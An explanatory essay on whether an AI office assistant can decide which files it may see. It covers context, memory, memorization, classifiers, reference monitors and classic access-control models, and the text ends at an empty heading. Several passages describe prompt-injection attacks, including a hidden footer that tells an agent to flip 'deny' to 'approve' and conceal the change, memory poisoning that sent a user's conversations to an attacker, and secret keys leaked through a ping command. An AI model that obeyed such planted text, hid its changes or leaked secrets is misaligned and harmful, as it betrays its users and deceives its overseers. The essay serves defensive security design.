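# Can an AI system decide what information it is forbidden to see?

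## What it means for an AI system to see something

Many companies now let AI assistants search employees' mailboxes, open documents and draft replies. These companies would rather keep some files from the assistants, such as pay records, legal advice and passwords. They may want an AI to sort the files because doing it by hand is slow, but an AI that reads a file to find out whether it is forbidden has already read it. How much that matters depends on what "seeing" a file means for a machine, and the word covers several different events.

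An AI office assistant at a small firm might work for a department manager and have access to the manager's mailbox and a folder. The folder contains project plans, invoices and a spreadsheet of what everyone in the department earns. The manager may read the spreadsheet, but the assistant may not, because it also writes mail to people who should not know their colleagues' pay. Real products are much like this. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of how office agents handle private information, assumes a "Work Copilot" that retrieves emails, documents, chat logs and calendar entries and sends what it gathers to other people.

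### Weights, context and stored memory

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and ordinary use does not change them.

A model receives information specific to its current task through its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens available to the model when it generates output. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents added along the way. Context is temporary and limited in size.

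Stored memory is text that the assistant keeps outside the model, in a file or a database, so that it outlasts the conversation. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes how this works with a formula that simplifies to y ~ f_θ(o + m). The model f, with weights θ, generates the output y from the current input o joined with m, the text that a search of the memory store has just returned. A stored note therefore doesn't affect the output until a search copies it into the context, and the weights stay the same throughout.

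A model only produces text, so it needs tools to open a file. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of recent emails about an office move. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for "office move". Ordinary software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then generates again, perhaps asking for an attachment, and this repeats until it writes the summary. A language model that works through a task in this way is called an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same task, in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a file, and the agent makes one tool call after another. The model therefore reaches every file through software that can refuse its request.

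### Four senses of seeing

In the plainest sense, the assistant sees the salary spreadsheet when the contents enter its context. For example, the manager asks for last year's travel budget, the assistant searches the folder for "budget", and the search tool returns the pay figures along with the travel figures. According to Anthropic, today's language models relate every token in the context to every other. Any word the assistant writes from then on may therefore depend on the pay figures, even in an email about something else. It is hard to work out afterwards which input shaped which output, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, treats this as an open research problem.

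Seeing in this sense can be partial. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can load just the first or last lines of a large file, and an assistant that did the same with the spreadsheet would see a few salaries and miss the rest. Once the software discards the context, the model holds no trace of the figures, but copies may survive elsewhere. Agents on long jobs compress a full context into a summary and continue from it, and that summary may include a pay figure. Logs can also keep copies. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which an agent attaches a file containing passwords to an outgoing message. The passwords reach the outside service and also remain in the agent's own record of its tool calls.

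The assistant can also keep the item in stored memory. While the spreadsheet is in its context, it writes the note "Sales lead earns 92,000, relevant to hiring plan." A month later, in a fresh conversation, a search of the memory store retrieves the note, giving the assistant the figure without opening the spreadsheet. Blocking the spreadsheet in the meantime would not affect the note, but the note is ordinary text that somebody can find and remove. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists deletion and access control among the features that a separate memory store has and a longer context lacks.

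Training stores information in a model's weights, where it is much harder to inspect. Suppose the firm trains a model on its own documents to teach it the house style, and nobody removes the spreadsheet first. The model may then memorize the pay figures. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines a training sequence as memorized when the model's weights encode it and give it very high probability. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50. For the spreadsheet, a tester could type an employee's name and job title and see whether the model produces the right salary.

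Models can memorize a great deal. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire novels, *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. Those were the extreme cases in an experiment on fourteen books. In many other cases, the output matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the text.

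A correct answer is still weak evidence that the model learned it from the file. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT exactly reproducing a passage of original prose that was not in its training data. The paper proposes comparing how readily the model generates the suspected training text with how readily it generates similar text that it cannot have trained on. In the office example, this would mean comparing the real pay rows with invented ones. Anyone can guess roughly what a junior accountant earns, so a model that generates both sets equally readily is probably guessing.

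Memory can also be stored in a model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a system that trains a user's memory, which agents usually keep as text, into the weights. The trained memory worked well for recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded, so the system also keeps a text store and checks answers against it. In an assistant built this way, deleting the note about the sales lead would not remove what had already been trained into the weights.

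Finally, the assistant can infer the contents of a file that it never opens. A message from the finance office gives the total pay of a three-person team as 210,000. In two other messages, members of the team mention their own salaries, 68,000 and 70,000. From the mailbox alone, the assistant can work out that the third member earns 72,000. Blocking the spreadsheet does not prevent this, and no single message contains the figure. The US government's term for combining harmless pieces of information in this way is "compilation". An executive order of December 2009, on the website of the Information Security Oversight Office, uses the term for an aggregation of existing unclassified items.

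An AI agent can sometimes learn confidential information from a file's name alone. Anthropic points out that folder structure, file names, sizes and timestamps all give an agent useful clues about what a file is for. These clues help the agent find things quickly, but an agent that lists a folder and sees "redundancies_sales_march.xlsx" has learned most of the secret before anyone decides whether it may open the file.

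The executive order's definition of access is broader than any of these. It covers the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so the assistant has access to the spreadsheet as soon as its permissions let it open the file, even if it never does. This rule is sensible for people, since nobody can check what a person with a key has looked at. The firm can check an agent a little more closely, because a complete log of tool calls shows which files entered its context.

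### Secrets and manipulation

An organisation may want to keep the salary spreadsheet from its assistant for confidentiality, even when the user is allowed to see it, because the assistant drafts messages to other people and what is in its context can end up in them. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that the chat function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar office assistant, summarised emails marked as confidential although customers' policies forbade it. The fault first came to light on January 21, 2026. Microsoft said, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the affected emails were ones the user had written, in the drafts and sent folders, and that nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. That may well be true, but the customers' policies still failed, because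 they applied to the assistant, not the user.

The other reason is integrity, which means keeping untrusted data from steering trusted actions. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates the two, so text in a document can work as a command. This is called prompt injection, and it can be harmless. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn recruitment spam becomes Olde English prose* describes a LinkedIn user who was tired of automated messages from recruiters. The user added a line to their profile telling any AI that scanned it to address them as "My Lord" and to write only in the Old English of about the year 900. Recruiters' software scanned the profile, and the user then received messages in that style.

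Anyone who can email the manager can use the same trick on the office assistant. More serious versions are easy to construct. One group of tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* uses documents such as audit memos that end in a hidden footer addressed to "the assistant". The footer changes a recorded decision from "deny" to "approve" and tells the agent not to mention the change. Injected text can also reach stored memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memory feature. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

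Forbidding the assistant to follow anything it reads would make it much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an entry in a software project's list of issues, finds that the entry depends on another one and decides to summarise both. The agent has changed its task because of what it read, and the user is probably glad. The researchers argue that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the job.

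Seeing information poses different risks to confidentiality and integrity. A leaked salary does harm when it reaches someone who should not have it, so a program that reads a salary spreadsheet but can't pass anything on does little damage. Injected text can manipulate the model that reads it, so any model that examines a suspicious email is exposed to its contents, even if the model's only job is to check the email.

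### Labels, clearances and errors

Computer security has established terms for rules about who may read what, many of them borrowed from military and government practice. A label is a mark attached to data that shows who may read it or how far it can be trusted. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, notes that labels mostly protect confidentiality and sometimes integrity, and that a label can be implicit, as when someone treats every message from a certain sender as not for public release. In the example, the spreadsheet has the label "HR only", most other files have "internal", and every email from outside the firm counts as "untrusted".

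A reader's clearance is the highest or widest set of labels that the person or program may read. The manager's clearance includes "HR only" and the assistant's stops at "internal". Many organisations also require a need to know, which means that the reader must need the particular information for the current task. The manager is cleared for the pay figures but does not need them to book a meeting room. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* similarly advises users of the company's agents to limit them to the data that the task requires, for instance by leaving them logged out of websites while they research a holiday.

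A screener applies the rules by deciding whether each item in the files may reach the agent. It can be any component, whether a model or a simple rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as content filters. If a filter reads the spreadsheet and holds it back, part of the AI system has seen the pay figures, but the assistant's model has not.

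When every file has a correct label, the screener only has to compare labels with clearances. When labels are missing, it has to judge the files themselves, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. The classifier gives each file a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be secret. The firm picks a threshold, and the screener withholds every file that scores at or above it. The screener can make a false alarm, which means withholding an ordinary file, or a miss, which means letting a secret file through.

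Suppose the folder has grown to 1,000 files, 20 of them secret, and the firm tries two thresholds. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Secret files withheld | Misses | False alarms | Ordinary files let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 931 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 147 | 833 |

Lowering the threshold catches one more secret but withholds 98 more files that the assistant could have used. Even at 0.5, most of the 67 files that the screener withholds are ordinary, because ordinary files are so much more common. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the screener, because at 0.5 it classifies 949 of 1,000 files correctly, while a screener that let everything through would classify 980 correctly and miss every secret.

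Attackers may also try to cause misses, which the table treats as chance events. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a gatekeeper correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker can send the firm the same email in a hundred different wordings, and only one has to score below the screener's threshold for the injected instruction to get through.

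## Why the decision seems circular

Suppose the firm tells its assistant to stay away from anything that reveals what people earn. Most of the 1,000 files in the manager's folder have no label, so somebody suggests that the assistant go through them and sort them itself. There is a short argument that this cannot work:

1. Whether a file is forbidden depends on what it says.
2. Only reading the file shows what it says.
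3. Whatever reads a file has seen it.
4. So the assistant cannot keep itself from forbidden files by judging them.

The difficulty is older than computers. A witness may refuse to answer a question if the answer would incriminate him. At Aaron Burr's trial in 1807, Chief Justice John Marshall noted that judges cannot weigh the effect of an answer without knowing it, and that telling them would take away the privilege the witness was claiming. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Marshall on this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a decision about military secrets. Economists call a version of this problem Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to inspect a piece of information before paying for it, but after the inspection the buyer already has it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this paradox to AI agents.

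The argument also relies on two unstated assumptions: that the assistant itself has to read the file, and that seeing the file causes the harm. People have challenged these assumptions as well as the numbered premises.

### Ways out of the argument

Many rules do not depend on a file's contents. The firm can block the assistant's access to the whole personnel folder, and ordinary software can apply that rule by checking where each file is stored. But the assistant then loses access to the holiday rota, which is also in the folder, and the rule does not cover salaries that somebody has pasted into a project plan.

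Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses a rule of this kind for untrusted email. For example, an agent might look up its user's account number and then open an attacker's email containing an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. A monitor outside the model withdraws the web-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads any untrusted email, so nobody has to judge whether this one is malicious. Dongol proves that if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, the agent leaks nothing it wouldn't have leaked if it had ignored injected instructions. The proof covers attackers who see the agent's messages but not their timing, and injections that each make a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. But an agent that loses its email tool under this rule can't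 answer the email it has just read.

Where the contents do matter, somebody may already know them. The payroll officer who typed the salaries can label the spreadsheet "HR only" when saving it, and the screener then needs only the label. Labelling fails for files that arrive from outside, old archives and files whose authors forget to label them. It also fails when a colleague adds pay figures to a file that was labelled before it had any.

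A screener can also infer what a file says from the circumstances. In the *Reynolds* case, a B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian observers asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial court ordered the government to produce the report so that the court could check it for secrets, and the government refused. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government. It held that officials' word alone was not enough, but that a judge should not insist on seeing a document, even privately, when the circumstances already show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The justices reasoned, without seeing the report, that it might well mention the secret equipment because the flight's purpose was to test it. A screener could likewise withhold "salaries_2026.xlsx" because of its name. But the name could mislead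 the screener, just as the circumstances could have misled the Court, and nobody could find the mistake without reading the document.

Another possible solution is to have something other than the assistant read the files. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the example of bomb-sniffing dogs, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The firm could similarly use a quarantined model that has no tools and can answer only "yes" or "no". This fails if the model can pass on more than its answer, or if text in a file can cause it to give the wrong one. It also doesn't settle who decided that the model could see the files.

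Cryptography can let a program process a file without seeing its contents. Homomorphic encryption lets the program compute on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result, so it never holds the readable text. Trask and colleagues say that many such techniques can, in theory, carry out any computation. In practice, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple jobs. The main alternative, in which several parties compute jointly without showing one another their inputs, needs a great many messages. Checking files against a list of account numbers is a realistic use, but running a large language model over 1,000 encrypted files would take far more computation.

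Finally, the firm may decide that the assistant can see salaries as long as it never passes them on. This is a reasonable view of confidentiality, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection. It also requires control over everything the assistant outputs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let an untrusted program process private data without the program leaking it to the program's owner. The program could encode the data in its bill, or in how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can measure. Lampson thought that a strict format could limit the leak through the bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more. An assistant that writes emails all day could leak far more than a few tens of bits.

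### Making, applying and enforcing a rule

Deciding what the assistant may see involves three jobs. Somebody makes the rule that pay information is off limits. Somebody or something determines that a particular file, "budget_v3.xlsx", contains pay information. Software enforces the rule by refusing to open the file. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for access rules, follows a tradition of separating these jobs. TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)* lists a policy administration point, which manages the rules, a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point.

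The circular argument is only about applying the rule. The firm can write a rule about pay without opening any files, and the software that enforces it needs only the decision on whether each file is forbidden.

An AI can help make the rules if it does so before it reads text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The narrowest suitable rule lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. A model could draft this rule from the request alone. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different rule, but by then its context may contain text written by strangers, which could influence the new rule. The firm could wipe the context and start again, which is secure but throws away the agent's work.

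A language model is most useful for applying the rule. It can recognise that a memo about "people adjustments in Q3" concerns redundancies, which a keyword list would probably miss. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that type commands into a computer terminal, notes that many commercial agent products already have a second model review each command before it runs. Such a reviewer will still produce some misses and false alarms.

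Language models are poorly suited to enforcement because nobody can prove that one will always follow a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the processor feature that stops stored data from running as a program, asking readers to imagine building a defence on a version that worked only with some probability. Most designs therefore leave enforcement to ordinary code. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents in industrial maintenance, calls a fixed policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence. In *Tether*, one component works out what a command would do, which can involve guesswork, and a separate policy engine, written in a language for machine-checked proofs, enforces the rules. Engineers can then improve the first component without changing the policy engine.

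### The clerk and the erased copy

Imagine a clerk with a pile of sealed envelopes who must put every letter about pay in a locked box without learning what anyone earns. He can't do this alone, because he has to sort the letters by their contents, which he can't see. If the senders stamp their pay letters "HR only", he can sort by the stamp. Otherwise somebody has to open the envelopes, and if the clerk does it, he will learn his colleagues' salaries.

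In principle, software can erase what it has read. For each file in the folder, the firm starts a second copy of the assistant's model. It gives the copy the file and the question "Does this reveal anyone's pay?", passes only the one-word answer to the assistant, and then erases the copy and its context. The two copies have the same weights, but neither can access the other's context. The salaries never enter the assistant's context or stored memory, and nobody has trained them into the weights.

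Whether "the system" has seen the file depends on what counts as the system. The copy was part of the firm's AI system, as a filter would be, but the assistant never had the file. If the firm made its rule to keep salaries out of emails, using a copy and then erasing it complies with the rule. If a client's contract says that no AI may process the client's files, the firm breaks the contract when the copy opens the first file, even if the firm later erases the copy. The executive order quoted earlier is also strict, because it counts even the opportunity to learn a secret as access.

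Philosophers have criticised the idea of splitting one mind into a part that knows something and a part that doesn't. Sigmund Freud explained repression with a "censor" that keeps certain wishes out of consciousness, but a censor would presumably have to recognise a wish in order to hold it back. Boag argues that Freud's account requires an impossible picture of the mind, and describes how Jean-Paul Sartre attacked the division into separate agents. The objection is weaker against software because an engineer can show that the two copies run as separate programs and that only one word passed between them, whereas nobody can show such a separation between Freud's censor and the conscious self.

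The firm has to fix the question in advance. If the assistant could choose its own questions, it could ask whether the sales lead earns at least 65,536 and keep halving the remaining range. Seventeen yes-or-no answers would identify any whole-number salary below 131,072.

It also has to make sure the copy is gone. Lampson required a confined program to be "memoryless", meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market built on this idea, where sellers give AI buyers temporary access to information that the buyers assess and then forget. Schlegel and Sun point out that people can't prove they have forgotten something and that computers can keep hidden copies. They suggest running such agents in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that hides its data even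 from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. However, researchers have extracted information from these environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory access.

### Who clears the screener?

The erased copy read every file in the folder, so somebody must have cleared it to. If the firm wants to keep its most sensitive files even from the copy, another screener has to read them first, and somebody has to clear that screener too. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* gives the example of a student who needs medical records for a research project. To prevent misuse, the records stay on the supervisor's computer, where the supervisor can watch the student. Now the supervisor could misuse them, so the university has to watch the supervisor, and somebody has to watch the university. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because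 each overseer also knows the secrets, and usually more of them than the one before. Some designs build such chains on purpose. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), a buyer starts a model to inspect information for sale, and that model can start another to help it decide, and so on.

A real chain of screeners has to end somewhere, and nothing checks the files before they reach the last one. If the last screener reads the files, it can see anything in the folder, so the firm must clear it for everything. If it doesn't read them, it must rely on something else, such as the label, the sender or the folder. A screener that works only on encrypted text counts as not reading them. Having two screeners check files for each other doesn't help, because whichever opens a file first sees it unchecked.

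This problem would be unsolvable if the firm wanted nobody to know the salaries. But the payroll officer already knows them, and can sort the pay files, or run a screening program on payroll's own computer, without anyone new finding out. Most secrets have someone who already knows them, and the chain can safely end with that person. An archive acquired with another company is harder, because there may be nobody at the firm who knows what is in it, and the firm then has to choose someone to expose to its contents.

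Lampson's confined programs lead to the same regress. If a confined program calls another program, the second program must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The supervisor, the software that runs all the other programs, cannot be confined, so the customer must trust it. Lampson argued that someone could write a trustworthy supervisor by finding and blocking every channel through which data might leak, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all.

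### The reference monitor

The question for the firm is then what kind of component deserves to stand at the end of the chain. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gave the answer that security engineers still use. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and worried that a malicious user would write programs to get at other people's data. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what its user may do. The study draws the list as a table. For the office, part of it might look like this:

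| | Project plans | Salary spreadsheet | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | read, write | read | read, send |
| Assistant | read | nothing | read, send |

When the assistant requests the spreadsheet, the monitor checks the assistant's row, finds the entry "nothing" and refuses. It doesn't need to read the file to do this.

Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof. It must run on every access, and any program exempt from its checks counts as part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing it works.

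The commercial systems of the time failed badly. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security apparatus. Together with its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

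The study's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), describes an attack on this system that could serve as a warning about screeners in general. A user's program asked for catalogue entries under made-up names such as 0, 1 and 2. To check each name, the operating system read part of its master catalogue, including other users' passwords, into the program's memory. It correctly rejected the request but did not clear the memory, so the program could read the passwords.

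A large language model would also fail Anderson's test, because it is far too large for anyone to check exhaustively and a prompt injection amounts to tampering. It can still advise a monitor. Anderson's panel separated advising from monitoring in 1972, when it left automatic methods for helping users classify their data out of the monitor and listed them as a separate research topic.

*Kairos* (2026) applies the three requirements to AI agents. It treats the model, its tools and its memory as a single untrusted unit, and routes all the unit's actions on the outside world through a few channels that a monitor controls. The trusted part consists of the monitor, the software that isolates the agent and the computer they run on. *Kairos* also has to assume that the model provider is not working with the attacker. An assistant that runs on another company's servers sends its context there, so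 the office firm is in effect giving that company clearance to see everything the assistant reads.

Even a perfect monitor can only enforce the list it has. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes another such monitor, assumes that the policy matches what the user wants, and its guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy allows. If the payroll officer mistakenly labels the salary spreadsheet "internal", the monitor will let the assistant read it every time.

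## Labels and permissions set before reading

Anderson's table needs an entry for each pair of reader and file, so 30 employees and 1,000 files would require 30,000 entries. Labels reduce the work because each file needs only one label and each reader only one clearance. When a reader asks for a file, the monitor compares the two, still without opening the file. A "confidential" stamp on the first page could not replace the label, because the assistant would have to read the page to find the stamp and might then ignore it.

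A plain list of who may read which file also has a gap, because it doesn't cover copies of the file. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry access to the copy. An AI office assistant that obeys an injected instruction can do the same damage.

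### No reading up, no writing down

In the 1970s Bell and LaPadula, at the research company MITRE, developed rules for the US Air Force that limit even a malicious program. In Sandhu's simplified version, λ(s) is the label of a running program s and λ(o) is the label of a file o:

- s can read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), so it cannot read up.
- s can write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o), so it cannot write down.

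The second rule stops Harry's editor from giving him a copy of Tom's file. A program that can read the file can only write the copy somewhere at least as secret, where Harry cannot open it.

A military label combines a level with a set of categories. Suppose the office firm uses three levels (public, internal and confidential) and two departments as its categories (HR and Sales). One label is at or above another if its level is at least as high and its departments include all of the other's. The manager runs the sales department, and the firm clears the assistant for "internal, Sales".

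| File | Label | Can the assistant read it? | Can it write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | public | yes | no |
| Notes on sales calls | internal, Sales | yes | yes |
| Holiday rota | internal, HR | no | no |
| Sales forecast | confidential, Sales | no | yes |
| Salary spreadsheet | confidential, HR | no | no |
| Sales bonus plan | confidential, HR and Sales | no | yes |

The rules let the assistant write to a forecast it cannot read, because this only moves information to a higher level. But the assistant could ruin figures it can't see. Sandhu notes that some systems therefore let a program write only at its own level.

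The ban on writing down is much harder to work with. Anything the firm sends to a customer is effectively public, so an assistant running at "internal, Sales" can't answer customers' emails. Bell and LaPadula's rule restricts military programs in the same way, but not people, because Bell and LaPadula trusted people not to leak. To write an unclassified document, someone with a Secret clearance logs in at the unclassified level. The manager could likewise start the assistant at "public" for customer mail, but then it couldn't read the notes from last week's call.

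*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) allowed exceptions for trustworthy programs if someone had shown they would not leak information. A small program that only prints invoices might pass this test, but nobody can show that a language model that writes free text will not leak.

### The mirror image for integrity

These rules protect secrets but do nothing about prompt injection. An email from a stranger contains no secrets, so any assistant may read it. Biba reversed the rules to deal with untrusted data. Under the strict policy in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a program can read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself.

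The firm would need a second set of labels for this. Its levels could be untrusted, staff and approved, and the department on each label would now show who vouches for the file. The assistant would run at "staff, Sales".

| File | Integrity label | Can the assistant read it? | Can it write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email from a stranger | untrusted | no | yes |
| Notes on sales calls | staff, Sales | yes | yes |
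| Price list | approved, Sales | yes | no |
| Payroll bank details | approved, HR | no | no |

An injected instruction in the stranger's email can't reach this assistant, and the assistant can't alter the prices. But it also can't help with mail from outside the firm, which is a large part of an office assistant's work. The 1977 report notes that strict integrity makes many files unreadable, and describes two looser policies. One lowers a program's level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, which carries labels forward after reading. The other lets a program read anything and bars it only from writing to more trusted files, which leaves the program responsible for checking what it reads. Carefully verified software could reasonably be given that responsibility, but a language model is a poor choice for it because it can't reliably separate data from instructions.

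The firm also shouldn't save effort by using a single label for both purposes. Sandhu points out that the two sets of rules would then restrict access in opposite directions, so a program could read and write only files with exactly its own label.

### Labels as a lattice

The office's three levels and four possible sets of departments (none, HR, Sales, both) make twelve confidentiality labels. Some pairs of labels can't be ranked. For example, "confidential, HR" is neither above nor below "internal, Sales", because it has the higher level but doesn't include Sales. Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that, under a few modest assumptions, such labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above them both (their join) and a highest label below them both (their meet).

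The join gives the label for combined information. A document that draws on the sales notes and the salary spreadsheet needs the higher of the two levels and both departments:

(internal, {Sales}) ⊕ (confidential, {HR}) = (confidential, {HR, Sales})

If the assistant has label p, reads files labelled a₁ to aₘ and writes to files labelled b₁ to bₙ, the two Bell-LaPadula rules amount to one condition:

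a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₘ ≤ p ≤ b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ

Here ⊗ is the meet. The assistant must be cleared for the combination of everything it reads, and everything it writes to must be at or above its label. Since the order is transitive, a secret can't reach a lower label through a chain of programs if each program obeys the rules. The number of possible labels doubles with every new department, but organisations use few of them. Sandhu cites a lattice, based on military practice, that had four levels and eight categories but used 21 of the 1,024 possible labels.

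The join doesn't protect a secret that can be worked out from items the assistant is allowed to read. Combining two "internal" items gives another "internal" item, so the lattice allows the assistant to subtract two salaries from a three-person team's total and obtain the third. Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, which Sandhu also describes, can help. Under it, a consultant may start with any bank's confidential information but can't then read another bank's. The firm could similarly let the assistant see either the team total or the individual salaries, but not both. Somebody would first have to notice that combining them could reveal a salary the assistant shouldn't see.

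People can also trust the mathematics too much. Bell and LaPadula's model came with a "Basic Security Theorem", which many people took as a reason to trust the model. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean replaced the ban on writing to lower classification levels with a rule that let programs copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The theorem shows only that a system stays secure if it starts secure and no step breaks the rules, not that the rules are good.

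### Searching only what the user may read

An assistant usually searches for files rather than requesting them by name, so the permission check has to happen inside the search. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because its documentation covers most of the steps.

Software builds an index before anyone asks a question. Microsoft's "semantic index" converts the text in an organisation's content into vectors, which are lists of numbers that let a search find passages with related meanings. A typical index also records where each passage came from and who may open the source.

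The manager then asks, "What did we agree with the Leeds office about travel?" The service identifies the manager from the sign-in. According to TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns*, Copilot expands the request with key words and references to company data, a process called grounding. Microsoft says grounding reaches only content the current user is authorised to access. The organisation can also add rules for the assistant itself. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator stops Copilot from summarising documents labelled as merger papers for anyone outside the merger group. Only passages that pass these checks should enter the model's context, which the model uses to write its answer.

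Removing forbidden passages after a search can leave the model with too few results. Suppose the search picks the ten best passages on "pay" and eight come from the salary spreadsheet, which the user may not read. The model gets only two passages, although the index may hold dozens of others that the user could read. Filtering first gives it the ten best permitted passages. The index also has to be updated when permissions change, or an employee who left the HR department this morning can still search HR files this afternoon. FINOS's *Data Filtering From External Knowledge Bases*, guidance for financial firms, suggests querying the source systems directly for this kind of search, with the user's permissions, instead of processing everything in advance.

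The alternative is to give the model everything and filter its answer. A filter can easily catch a salary of "92,000", but it is harder to catch "a little over ninety", the same figure as a monthly amount, or advice that the sales lead "won't accept less than her current package, so offer six figures". By the time the filter runs, the model has already read any injected instruction, and an agent may have used the salary in a tool call, such as a web search or a calendar invitation, that never appears in the final answer. FINOS recommends output filtering only as a second line of defence. It is still worth having because it can catch secrets that the first check missed and ones the model has worked out from harmless passages.

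### The confused deputy

Permission checks only help if they check the right person's permissions. Suppose the firm installs one assistant for everyone in the office and gives it an account that can open every folder. A junior salesperson asks what the sales lead earns. The monitor looks up the assistant's account, finds that it may read the salary spreadsheet, and opens the file. The salesperson gets the figure even though every check succeeded.

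Computer scientists call the assistant in this story a confused deputy, which is a program that has broad permissions and uses them on behalf of someone with narrower ones. In the standard example, which predates AI agents, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its users can't access. A user names that file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the billing data.

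The usual remedy is to run the agent with no more rights than the person it is working for. In Sandhu's account of access control, every running program belongs to exactly one user. The agent should run at the meet of its own clearance and the user's, which is the lower of the two levels with only the categories they share. An assistant cleared for "internal, HR and Sales", working for a salesperson cleared for "confidential, Sales", should run at "internal, Sales". If it posts its answer in a group chat, the meet should include everyone in the chat. Overnight jobs that nobody in particular requested also need an owner, and people may be tempted to give them the all-powerful account.

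Prompt injection creates a confused deputy problem that this remedy doesn't fix. The stranger who sends the email has no rights in the firm, but the assistant that obeys it has the manager's rights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a similar attack on Claude Code. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. The agent put the keys in the name of the computer to look up, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed ping without it. A strict ban on writing down would have blocked the attack, but only if the people who wrote the rules had recognised that ping counts as writing.

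### Where labels go wrong

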